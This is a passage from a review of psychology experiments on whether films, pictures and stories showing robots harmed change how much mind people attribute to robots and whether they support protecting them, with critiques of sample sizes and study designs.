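De Freitas and colleagues tried to change beliefs about robot minds directly. They randomly assigned 200 people to watch a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Belief that robots could eventually be conscious averaged 6.36 out of 10 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. The first group was also more comfortable with robot staff in shops and restaurants. No group watched a neutral video, so it isn't clear whether the first talk increased comfort or the second reduced it.

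The researchers then let participants choose which organisation would receive a dollar. Fifty per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. The difference was not significant (p = .201), but reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 385 people per group. Even a significant difference would be weak evidence of moral concern, because the researchers described the society as promoting human-like robots, not protecting them.

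### What the control group should watch

Appel and colleagues chose a good control film for testing the effect of a robot character. Both films were little-known science fiction from summer 2012, lasted just under an hour and a half and had the same online rating. Viewers also found them about equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 out of 7). But the experiment can't show whether fiction was necessary, because a documentary about care robots might have made people's ideas just as clear.

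Two experiments on attitudes to animals used different comparison texts and produced different results. In *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*, Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022) gave 363 people in Britain one of three texts about a monkey called Clotho: one from a novel, one adapted from a true story, or a factual description of the species. Concern for animal welfare did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .347). In a second experiment, 121 people read either the fictional story or a true story unrelated to animals. Readers of the fiction showed more concern and were more willing to donate to an animal charity.

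The first comparison tests whether fiction does more than other writing about the same animal. The second tests whether a story about a mistreated monkey does more than a story about something else, so it can't show that fiction was responsible. The second result was also unreliable. When Petterson and colleagues made the abuse more severe in a similar experiment with 184 people, the story had no significant effect on concern or donations. In a final experiment with 290 people, fiction increased concern more than non-fiction did but didn't affect donations.

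A researcher studying attitudes to robot rights could divide people into four groups and show them a drama about a suffering android, a documentary about the same kind of machine, a drama about a suffering human, or an unrelated film. With 393 people per group, the study would need 1,572 participants. Using several films of each kind would be better, because a result based on one drama may be due to its actors or script.

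### Sympathetic and hostile portrayals

*Robot and Frank* is about a friendship, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have produced more negative results. Researchers who use both kinds of film need to analyse the results for each kind separately, because opposite effects could cancel out.

But suffering machines don't always attract sympathy. De Freitas and colleagues asked 519 people to imagine robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. They told one group nothing more, another that the robots' parts eventually wear out, and a third that the robots work in radioactive mines and die early from the damage. Moral concern averaged 51 out of 100 in the first group, 49 in the second and 35 in the third. People in the third group also thought the robots were less able to understand harm. The researchers argue that people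 play down robots' minds to feel better about using them for unpleasant work.

Brandt's digital copy is also exploited, yet students who saw more of it felt more concern. Point of view may explain the difference, since *Black Mirror* shows the training from the copy's side, while the description of the mines presents the work as sparing humans. Nobody has tested this directly, but a researcher could film the same events once from the machine's point of view and once from its owner's.

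### Delay and disguise

A questionnaire straight after a film may measure a passing mood. Brandt took no later measurement, whereas Appel and colleagues found that people's clearer ideas lasted about 16 days. In an earlier experiment by Małecki and colleagues, which Petterson and colleagues describe, a story about a mistreated animal increased concern for animal welfare a week later, but the effect was gone after two months. A study of robot rights could therefore measure attitudes after a week and again after two months.

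Some participants drop out during a delay, though. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' studies, only 688 of 900 people took part in the main survey two days after the first. At that rate, a researcher would have to start with about 515 people per group to finish with 393.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Lima and colleagues called their task "What Do You Think About Robots and AI?" and asked about the same rights before and after the cards. De Freitas and colleagues had people write why the professor's arguments were probably true before answering any questions, which helps people absorb a message but also makes the expected answers obvious. By contrast, Pauketat and colleagues advertised their Corion experiments as a "Social Science Study", which made people less likely to sign up because they were interested in AI.

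Adkins and Castle randomly assigned people to watch a film with no political message, a subtle one or an explicit one, and found that popular films can influence political attitudes. They varied how obvious the message was because earlier research suggested that people are easiest to persuade when they don't notice a political message. An android drama may therefore shift attitudes more if nobody introduces it as a film about robot rights.

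Researchers can also hide the purpose by presenting the film and the questionnaire as separate studies, or by mixing questions about robots with questions about animals, companies and rivers. Measuring behaviour would help too, because people who want to please a researcher may agree with a statement more readily than they give up money. Researchers could use a game like Allen and Caviola's, in which people can earn money by harming an AI. If people who had watched a film with a sympathetic android a week earlier harmed the AI less often than people who had watched a control film, that would be stronger evidence than agreement with a statement about cruelty.

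## Does seeing a robot harmed make people see a mind in it?

Many science fiction stories show someone mistreating a machine. In Brandt's experiment, students who saw more of the digital copy's ordeal felt more concern for it. Psychologists have also tested whether harm changes how much mind people see in a robot, and two theories predict opposite results.

### How harm could add a mind or take one away

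The harm-made mind is the tendency to attribute more mind to something after seeing it harmed. The term comes from *The Harm-Made Mind*, a 2013 article by Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner. The explanation for it draws on Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), who argue that people understand any wrong act as involving an agent who intends the act and a patient who suffers from it. If a film shows a man burning a robot's face with a blowtorch, viewers who think the act is wrong would therefore tend to see the robot as able to suffer.

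1. The burn and the man's obvious intent make the scene look like cruelty.
2. Cruelty needs a victim as well as a culprit, and the robot is the only candidate.
3. A victim is something that can suffer, so the viewer becomes more willing to think that the robot feels pain.
4. Something that feels pain probably has other feelings too, so the viewer sees more mind in the robot generally.

Psychologists call this filling of the empty role "dyadic completion". It reverses the usual order of moral reasoning, in which someone first decides that a robot can feel and then concludes that burning it is wrong. According to the theory, the process is automatic, so it can happen even in a viewer who would say on reflection that the robot feels nothing.

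Ward and his colleagues tested the idea with written stories. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes one in which a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. People who read it attributed more mind to the patient than people who read that the nurse had done her job. Intentional harm also led people to attribute more mind to a robot and to a corpse.

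The rival theory is dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to others. Vaes (2026) describes a mechanistic form of it, in which people associate someone with objects or machines and deny them emotion, warmth and depth. Mistreatment could encourage this because harm is easier to accept if people believe the victim can't feel it. De Freitas and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their participants showed less moral concern for robots that die early in radioactive mines.

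Ward's team also found dehumanisation, but the victim was a fully conscious person. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes a story about Sharon, a woman whose boss physically abuses her. Compared with people who read a version without the abuse, readers of this story thought Sharon was less aware and less able to feel pain. The researchers concluded that harm leads people to see more mind in things that seem to have little of it, and less in people who are fully conscious.

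That conclusion makes it hard to predict how people will react to an android in a film. Seeing someone hurt the android should make viewers see more mind in it if they regard it as a machine, but less if they have already accepted it as a person.

### Distress at a toy dinosaur

The best-known experiments with footage of robot abuse measured viewers' emotions, not whether they believed the robot had a mind. A 2013 news item, Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, reported two of them. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues described the first in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012). Forty volunteers watched one video of a person being friendly to Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur, and another of a person torturing it. Pleo purred and babbled when the person was affectionate, and cried and made choking noises during the abuse.

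The volunteers were more physically aroused during the torture video than during the friendly one. They also reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones after it, and expressed empathic concern for the robot. The experiment found no difference in reactions between volunteers who had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand and those who had never seen it. But if half the volunteers were in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of getting to know the robot.

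Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer presented the second experiment, on empathy towards humans and robots, at a conference in London in June 2013. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan 14 people as they watched someone treat a human, a robot or an inanimate object affectionately or harshly. Brain responses to affection were similar for the human and the robot, but abuse of the human caused more concern. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019) add in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* that the right putamen, a region involved in processing emotion, responded more strongly to violence against the human.

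None of these measures shows that anyone thought Pleo could suffer, though headlines about people feeling empathy for robots are fair summaries of the results. Arousal is a particularly poor guide to belief, since a recording of a crying baby might raise it even in someone who knows no baby is there. Similar brain activity doesn't imply similar beliefs either, and 14 people is a very small sample for comparing responses to humans and robots.

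People also report that their feelings about a robot don't match their beliefs about it. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), one participant said a mistreated six-legged robot was "not real and has no feelings" but that the abuse was still a little saddening.

Cross and colleagues tested whether spending time with a robot would strengthen the reaction. They lent 26 students a small toy robot called Cozmo and told them to spend at least half an hour a day with it for five days. Before and after, the students lay in a scanner and watched ten-second videos in which Cozmo or a woman appeared to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation. Time with the robot did not increase the students' brain response to its apparent pain. None of the students regularly watched films or series about robots, so the experiment can't show whether science fiction fans would react differently.

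### Does a wound make a robot seem more capable of feeling?

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, measured mind perception directly. They showed each of 253 people one computer-generated picture of a human or robotic face. In half of the pictures, the face had a fairly severe burn. A hand also pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower, so that the researchers could separate the effect of an injury from the effect of someone's intentions.

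People attributed more mind to the burned faces (p = .01). The effect was small, and the averages for the two kinds of face, with the taser and flower versions combined, show where most of it came from:

| Average, from 1 to 7 | Robot, unharmed | Robot, burned | Human, unharmed | Human, burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can feel pain | 2.06 | 2.61 | 4.65 | 5.64 |
| Mind | 2.13 | 2.35 | 4.12 | 4.90 |
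| Viewer's empathy | 2.65 | 3.19 | 4.32 | 4.93 |

The burn raised perceived mind by 0.22 points for the robot and by 0.78 for the human. With about 63 people looking at each version of the robot, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.22. The two increases did not differ significantly (p = .139), so the burn may have had the same effect for both faces. But the robot's results on their own are not convincing evidence that seeing a robot harmed makes people see a mind in it.

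The human result also conflicts with Ward and his colleagues' conclusion that harm reduces the mind people see in a conscious human, as it did for Sharon. Here, harm increased it. One difference is that Küster and Swiderska's participants could see the injury, while those who read about Sharon had only a description of the abuse.

Küster and Swiderska then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through another variable and the part that doesn't. The burn's effect through perceived pain and empathy was 0.54 points on the mind scale, 0.30 through pain and 0.25 through empathy (the figures are rounded). Almost none of the effect remained when they held both constant. This fits the idea that people see an injury, infer pain, feel for the victim and then see more of a mind.

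This support is weaker than it sounds, because a capacity for pain is already part of having a mind. The mind scale covered fear, pleasure, emotions and similar capacities, and people who think a robot can feel pain will tend to think it can feel fear as well. As in Appel and colleagues' film experiment, random assignment tested only the first step of the chain, so people may feel empathy because they see more mind in a face.

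Whether the hand held a taser or a flower did not significantly affect perceived mind (p = .113), but it did affect the dehumanisation score, which was higher with the taser. That score came from statements about treating the face as an object or as a means to an end. Participants may have been describing how the person with the taser treated the face, in which case they could agree with the statements without denying it a mind themselves.

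### Harm in a story about a robot called George

The largest of these experiments on perceived mind used text. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated Ward and colleagues' robot experiment twice, with 429 and then 677 people. Participants read about George, a complex social robot, and his caretaker, Dr Richardson. In one version Dr Richardson regularly oils George's circuits, and in the other he stabs a scalpel into George's sensors because he envies the robot's creator. In the second experiment, Dr Richardson is the creator and knowingly harms George out of boredom.

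Some participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and others read that he had no emotional abilities. Everyone rated how much they agreed that George could feel pain and answered 18 questions about his other mental capacities.

| Average, from 1 to 7 | Emotional robot, unharmed | Emotional robot, harmed | Unemotional robot, unharmed | Unemotional robot, harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
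| Can feel pain, first experiment | 2.61 | 2.95 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Can feel pain, second experiment | 2.14 | 2.73 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Mind, first experiment | 3.82 | 3.76 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Mind, second experiment | 3.58 | 3.39 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Harm raised the pain ratings by about 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations in the two experiments, less than the smallest effect in the original article (0.38). The harmed robot's average rating stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4 in every condition, so harm mostly moved readers from strong to milder disagreement that George could feel pain.

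Reading the harmful version did not raise the mind ratings overall. The difference in ratings between readers of the harmful and harmless versions was −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second, and neither was significant.

The description of George affected readers' ratings much more than whether he was harmed. Readers who were told that he could detect and show emotions rated his capacity for pain 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than readers who were told that he couldn't, while harm raised the ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of the description, because the other version explicitly ruled out emotional abilities. Still, if fiction works the same way, an android's tears and conversation may do more to suggest a mind than a scene in which someone hurts it.

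### Two effects that cancel out

Wieringa and colleagues argue that harm both raised and lowered perceived mind. In the second experiment, the abuse increased pain ratings by about 0.41 points, and each extra point on the pain scale went with about 0.49 points more mind. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.20. But when the researchers compared people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the abuse saw 0.21 points less mind in George:

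0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01

The first experiment gave a similar result, 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05. Wieringa and colleagues interpret the positive part as the harm-made mind and the negative part as possible dehumanisation. They suggest that readers may automatically see a victim and then, with time to think, play down its mind to justify the harm. They also suggest that people find a robot with a mind unsettling and deny its mind to feel less uneasy.

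A simpler possibility is that the story changed only people's answers about pain. Suppose Nadia is sceptical about robots and would normally rate George 1 for pain and 2 for mind, while Tom would give him 2 and 3. Nadia reads about the abuse and raises her pain rating to 2, but leaves her mind rating at 2. Tom reads the harmless version and gives his usual ratings. They now agree about pain, but Nadia's mind rating is one point lower than Tom's. In a mediation analysis of many people like them, harm would appear to reduce perceived mind, although it didn't lower anyone's mind rating.

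If harm has no effect on mind ratings, and some people tend to give higher ratings for both pain and mind, the analysis will always produce a positive indirect effect and a negative direct effect of the same size. Wieringa and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. Their data are therefore evidence of a small effect of harm on perceived pain, but not good evidence that readers dehumanised George. An experiment could better test whether people talk themselves out of seeing a mind by making some answer quickly and others slowly. If they do, harm should raise mind ratings more in the hurried group.

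*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) found a similar pattern in how much people like robots. Earlier research had found that people dislike robots with human-like minds, and Grundke and colleagues hoped empathy would counteract this. In their first experiment, 559 US adults read either that a robot was a simple tool or that it could think and feel, then watched a 50-second video of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the harmful version, a man with a hockey stick keeps pushing a box out of the robot's reach and finally knocks the robot to the ground. In the neutral version, the robot puts boxes on a shelf and walks about.

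The video of the robot being mistreated raised empathy from 2.35 to 3.45 on a five-point scale, an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. Liking rose much less, from 3.70 to 3.84. Describing the robot as having a mind made no significant difference to either rating, and viewers did not feel significantly more empathy for a mistreated robot described this way than for one described as a tool.

In the second experiment, 396 people watched videos of about 80 seconds in which a narrator described the robot. This time, viewers felt more empathy for the robot when it was described as having a mind than when it was described as a tool (2.70 compared with 2.07), and they liked it more. But harm again had no greater effect on responses to the robot with a mind than on responses to the tool. Harm raised empathy only from 2.23 to 2.55, and liking was slightly lower after the harmful video (3.42 compared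 with 3.56, not significant).

In both experiments, people who felt more empathy liked the robot more, and harm had a positive indirect effect on liking through empathy (0.40 points in the first and 0.12 in the second). Subtracting these from the overall differences leaves a residual effect of about −0.26 points in each, meaning that among people with equal empathy, those who had seen the robot harmed liked it less. Grundke and colleagues think the robot may have looked incompetent. This is plausible, because in the first experiment it finished its job in one video and ended up on the floor in the other. Part of the residual could also arise like the difference between Nadia and Tom, if warm-hearted people rate both their own empathy and any robot generously.

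### Film, pictures and text

Some of the studies used film and others measured whether harm to a robot affects how much mind people see in it, but none did both.

| Study | What people saw or read | What harm was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues | Film of a toy dinosaur | Arousal, feelings, empathic concern |
| Imaging follow-up | Film of a human, a robot and an object | Brain activity, concern |
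| Grundke and colleagues | Film of a humanoid robot | Empathy, liking |
| Küster and Swiderska | Still pictures of faces | Perceived pain and mind, empathy |
| Ward, Olsen and Wegner | Written stories | Perceived pain and mind |
| Wieringa and colleagues | Written stories | Perceived pain and mind |

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, also showed people videos of mistreated robots, but they measured anger and social distance.

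The Pleo videos resemble a science fiction film in that the robot moves and makes sounds as if objecting to its treatment. Atlas has no face and shows no such reaction. In neither case, though, have viewers spent an hour following the robot's history or goals. Both robots are also real machines, whereas a film audience knows that an actor is playing the android. The story of George is only two paragraphs long, but its villain has a motive, so its plot is closer to fiction than that of the Atlas clip. It leaves readers to imagine the injury, while Küster and Swiderska's pictures show the injury but give no reason for it.

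Film viewers only watch what happens to a robot, and taking part may have more effect on how much mind people see in it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to read about a relative's broken housework robot. Those who imagined repairing it themselves rated it as more capable of pleasure than did those who imagined only moving it to the next room. When the relative did the repairing or moving instead, the repair made no difference to the ratings. If the ratings had risen only because the robot worked again, they should have risen when the relative repaired it too. If taking part also matters when a robot is harmed, a video game in which the player hurts or rescues an android may change perceived mind more than a film does. However, Ward's readers were also onlookers, and they did see more mind in the victims.

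Many fictional robots harm people. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) tested text, images and short animations of robots hurting people, and found that this behaviour led people to dehumanise the robots. A film in which an abused android turns on its owner could therefore both raise and lower how much mind viewers see in the android, and a questionnaire after the film would measure only the net effect.

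Grundke and colleagues had a separate group of 423 people watch the videos from their second experiment and rate how much mind the robot had and how much harm it suffered. They used the mind ratings to check that the narrator's description had worked. Comparing these ratings between the harmful and neutral videos would be a simple, direct test of whether watching someone knock a robot down makes people see more mind in it.

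## Does footage of robot abuse lead people to want robots protected?

Someone who watches a man knock a robot to the ground may feel sorry for the robot without deciding that the man did something wrong, or may decide that he did without concluding that the law should protect robots.

Researchers have often found that people sympathize with abused robots and disapprove of the people who abuse them. There is much less evidence that footage of abuse changes moral views. One experiment showed people either abuse clips or harmless ones and asked whether the robot deserved protection. The abuse affected the answers for only one of the two robots. None of these studies compared support for robot rights between people who had seen a robot abused and people who hadn't.

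### Anger and pity

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* describes a 2025 experiment in which 201 people each watched one of three online videos, edited to about 35 seconds. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot, called Two-Foot in the study, until it falls over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid made by Unitree.

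| Average | Spider | Two-Foot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry facial expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers of the two more human-like robots reported more anger than viewers of the spider. For guilt, only the difference between Two-Foot and the spider was clearly significant. Software also counted viewers' angry expressions through their webcams. Two-Foot, which viewers found the eeriest, drew the most, but the average was less than one brief expression for every two people.

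Everyone in this experiment saw abuse, so the results can't show how much of the anger the abuse caused. They also can't show that a human-like body made viewers angrier, because the three robots were abused in different ways. Yang and colleagues, whose paper appears to describe the same 201 people, report that the abusers laughed at Two-Foot and the humanoid while kicking them. The laughter, rather than the robots' shape, may have caused the extra anger.

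In *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) looked for similar reactions among people who had not signed up for a study. They analysed 103,413 comments on 12 YouTube videos of people abusing humanoids, animal-like robots and delivery carts. Six language-analysis programs labelled each comment positive, negative or neutral. All six agreed on 27,427 comments, most of them negative. One typical phrase, "poor Austin", referred to a delivery robot and appeared 224 times.

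People therefore also express sympathy for robots when no researcher has asked for it. It is harder to say how common this sympathy is among viewers, because the "negative" label covered pity, anger at the abuser and moral condemnation, and three of the programs were told to count jokes and fears about robots taking revenge as negative too. When Tolj and colleagues kept only the comments on which all six programs agreed, references to science fiction disappeared from the negative comments, but this meant discarding almost three quarters of the data.

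"Poor robot" appeared 560 times in the 57,766 comments on which the three simpler programs agreed, or about once per hundred comments. Viewers can express pity in other ways, so this is a minimum. Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, came up 365 times under the humanoid videos alone. Many people evidently think of science fiction when they see a real robot mistreated, often science fiction in which robots are dangerous.

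Commenters are also a small and unusual part of the audience. The most popular video, of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, had 40.7 million views and 47,104 comments, or one comment for every 865 views. Tolj and colleagues did not analyse comments on videos in which robots weren't abused, so they can't tell how much of the negativity was due to abuse.

The type of robot made almost no difference to the comments. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was between .03 and .09. This seems to conflict with the experiment on three robots, but the label "negative" doesn't show how angry a comment is, so viewers could have been much angrier about one robot than another without changing the result.

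### Which robot deserves protection

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) ran the most direct test of whether abuse footage changes moral views, reported in *I saw it on YouTube!*. They randomly assigned 160 people to watch one of five videos. Four were Boston Dynamics videos of Atlas and the four-legged, doglike robot Spot. Two showed what the robots could do, and two showed people interfering with them, for example by hitting them with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which nobody harmed.

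The researchers made different comparisons for different questions:

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much mind does the robot have? | Abuse and harmless clips of Spot and Atlas | No overall effect of abuse |
| Does it deserve compassion and protection? | The same | Abuse raised ratings for Atlas but not for Spot |
| How wrong was the treatment? | Abuse clip of Atlas and abuse clip of Spot | Slightly more wrong for Atlas |
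| What will AI do for people? | All four Boston Dynamics clips and the Roomba clip | More hope after the Boston Dynamics clips |

Küster and colleagues had expected abuse to raise ratings of the robots' minds (the harm-made mind effect), but overall it did not (p = .649). Viewers thought Spot was less conscious in the abuse clip than in the harmless one (p = .006). The harmless clip shows Spot opening a door, and the researchers suggest that this unexpected ability made it seem conscious. Spot scored higher than Atlas for experience (2.06 versus 1.57 out of 7) and agency (3.76 versus 3.09).

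People who saw Atlas being abused thought it deserved more compassion and protection than people who saw the harmless clip of Atlas did (p = .002). The abuse of Spot had no such effect (p = .623). Viewers of the abuse of Atlas also thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than viewers of the abuse of Spot thought Spot did (p = .006), even though Atlas seemed to have less of a mind. Küster and colleagues conclude that people may grant a robot moral status without first deciding that it is conscious.

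That conclusion needs more evidence. Only about 32 people saw each clip, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between two clips. The clips also varied in length, from 46 seconds to 2 minutes 41 seconds. The longest showed Atlas doing ordinary tasks as well as being abused, and its viewers may have grown fonder of the robot because they watched it for longer.

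Viewers did not condemn the abuse strongly either. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), the treatment of Atlas averaged 3.13 and the treatment of Spot 3.91, which is almost exactly neutral. The difference was barely significant (p = .048), and was just short of significance when the researchers adjusted for gender (p = .060). The people in the videos were testing the robots' balance and skill, which may have made the blows look like part of a job.

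Hopes for future AI averaged 5.49 out of 7 after the Spot clips, 5.31 after the Atlas clips and 4.85 after the Roomba clip. Viewers of the Boston Dynamics robots were also more worried about AI taking jobs, although the overall score for concerns did not differ significantly. These results compare people who saw an advanced robot with people who saw a vacuum cleaner. They can't isolate the effect of seeing abuse, because the researchers combined the abuse clips with the harmless ones. The questions were also about what AI might do for people or to them, such as making work easier or starting wars, rather than what people owe to machines.

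### The same violence against a man and a robot

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared violence against robots with violence against people using a video by the special-effects company Corridor Digital. In the video, released in June 2019, people torment what looks like Atlas while it tries to move boxes. They kick it, insult it and eventually shoot at it, until it turns on them. The company had filmed an actor in a tracksuit and used his recorded movements to place a computer-generated Atlas over him. It gave the researchers both versions, so they could show the same violence with either a man or a robot as the victim.

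Bartneck and Keijsers cut each version into 16 clips, 14 of abuse and 2 of the victim fighting back. Each participant watched one version and rated the behaviour in every clip from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required). On average, participants rated abuse of the man 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant (p = .275).

People may still have found one more wrong than the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the robot's abuse being 0.10 points less acceptable than the man's to 0.36 points more acceptable, so a large gap is unlikely, but a small or moderate one isn't. The analysis also excludes 39 of the 166 participants, who had seen the video before or thought it looked unrealistic. They were less inclined to attribute human qualities to animals and nature, and more of them came from the group that saw the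 man (25, compared with 14). With everyone included, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable than abuse of the man (2.61 compared with 2.41, p = .076).

The exclusions matter even more for fiction. The video was a scripted story with an actor and visual effects, but Bartneck and Keijsers wanted viewers who took it for real footage and removed those who didn't. They would have removed almost everyone in a cinema audience. The experiment shows how people judge violence against a robot they believe is real, and viewers who know the robot is a visual effect might judge the violence differently.

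The method would suit a study of fiction well. Many screen robots are played by actors, whose flinches and stumbles may make the machine seem to suffer. A researcher could film one scene and make several versions that differ only in the robot's body. The versions in this study matched almost perfectly, although the robot version of the gunshot clip had extra smoke and sparks, and the actor had deliberately moved rather stiffly.

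When the victims fought back, participants judged the man and the robot differently. The man's retaliation averaged 3.74 and the robot's 2.99 (p = .003), and participants thought the robot's was more abusive, although the movements were identical. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people give robots the same protection from harm as humans but not the same right to defend themselves. Films about robots that rise up against their makers could also have made the robot look more threatening.

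### Objecting to the abuser

In 2015 many people complained online about a video of Boston Dynamics employees kicking the robot Spot. The animal rights organisation PETA said it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident, but most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate. PETA could object to the kicking without thinking that anyone had wronged Spot.

Philosophers have given reasons for this position. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* describes a Kantian argument that cruelty to robots could make people crueller in general, which holds only if cruelty to robots does have that effect. It also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people who spend their free time torturing robots aren't developing the character traits that make for a good life. Her objection applies even if the robot feels nothing and no one else gets hurt later.

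*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) tested a related claim by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that viciousness towards robots is real viciousness but doubts that kindness to them is real virtue. In the study, 146 US adults read short texts about people treating robots well or badly and rated those people's virtues from 1 to 10. On average, the worst behaviour scored about 3.1 and the best about 7.9, each roughly 2.4 points from the middle of the scale, so participants praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty. But the virtue ratings were all about the human, so a participant could have given an abuser a low score because he hurt the robot or because only a nasty person would want to.

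If people object to abuse only because of what it shows about the abuser, the victim's nature should matter less. Researchers can test this by keeping the act the same and changing the victim. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) did so with written descriptions in *Pay Them No Mind*. They told some of 193 people that a robot had its own personality and got upset when mistreated, and told the others that it only mimicked emotions. Everyone then read about a person mistreating the robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes.

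Condemnation averaged 3.27 out of 7 among people who had read that the robot had a mind and 2.96 among the others (p = .034), both below the midpoint of 4. So what people believe about the robot affects how they judge its treatment, though not by much. Condemnation was also somewhat higher when the robot protested, but an unemotional protest raised it nearly as much as an emotional one. Readers may simply have disliked someone ignoring a request to stop.

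Other researchers have also found that reactions depend on the victim. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017) reports an experiment with 80 people, who perceived more mistreatment when the target of aggression was a robot than when it was a computer. PsyPost's *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots* describes an experiment in which 532 people read about a sexual assault on a robot. They blamed the attacker less when the robot was described as a sex robot than when it was described as a social robot. These results are hard to explain if people object equally to all aggression, whatever the target.

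Even so, changing the victim doesn't fully separate the two kinds of objection. A man who kicks a robot is crueller if he thinks it can suffer. Telling readers that the robot has a mind may therefore make them think worse of him as well as feel more concern for the robot.

A better experiment would separately vary whether a robot can feel pain and whether its abuser believes it can. For example, four versions of a film could show a man named Martin kicking an android, one for each combination. Viewers who care about Martin's character should condemn him most when he thinks he is causing pain. Those who care about the android should want it protected whenever it can feel pain, even if Martin believes it can't.

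A simpler method is to ask people for their reasons, as the researchers did in the experiment with three robots. Many viewers of the spider said it was only a machine, or objected to the waste of someone's property. Viewers of the other two robots more often criticised the people in the video. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Others compared the robot to a mistreated animal or called it defenceless, which sounds more like concern for the robot. Some expressed both views.

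These answers are the best evidence on what people are objecting to, though *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* doesn't report how many people gave each reason. It also calls the Unitree robot a humanoid in one part and a four-legged, animal-like robot in another, so its account of which reasons people gave for which robot isn't entirely reliable. Küster and colleagues can to some extent separate disapproval of the human's behaviour from concern for the robot, because they asked about both the behaviour and what the robot deserved. Bartneck and Keijsers asked only about the behaviour. The YouTube analysis can't separate the two, because it counted both pity for a robot and contempt for its abuser as negative.

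### Condemning abuse and joining in

If people think a robot deserves protection, we would expect them to treat it better themselves. Keijsers and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a small toy robot that drives about and chirps. Beforehand, half read that Vector could think and feel, and the other half read that it couldn't. The researchers told everyone to try various commands and actions, including some that made Vector act upset, such as calling it a bad robot, holding it in the air and shaking it upside down.

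People who had read that Vector had a mind condemned such treatment more, averaging 3.98 out of 5 compared with 3.57 among the other participants (p = .042). But when the researchers asked them to choose a review to display beside Vector at a public open day, they were no less likely to pick a condescending one (p = .262). Keijsers and colleagues conclude that making a robot seem to have a mind may not discourage people from bullying it.

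There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. With about 34 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 34 percentage points or more in the share of people who chose a condescending review. Choosing a condescending review was also a strange measure of mistreatment. One of the two condescending reviews called Vector "an adorable robot companion" and said it was cute, and people who rated the reviews beforehand placed this one slightly on the "not condescending" side of the scale.

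People who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose a condescending review, with the odds about tripling for each extra point of condemnation. This makes sense if people who had grown fond of Vector liked the affectionate tone, but would be very odd if choosing the review were an act of cruelty. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people who believe in a robot's mind would hurt it.

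People's feelings while mistreating a robot may be easier to change. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in which people had to shake a robot violently. They were more likely to feel guilty if it made a crying sound or widened its eyes to look sad, though feeling guilty isn't the same as refusing to shake it.

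### From disapproval to the law

Yang and colleagues asked viewers of the three abuse videos whether society should have rules or laws to protect robots. They grouped the answers by type of robot and by the viewers' moral outlook. Viewers counted as more progressive if they put care and fairness further ahead of loyalty, authority and purity than other viewers did.

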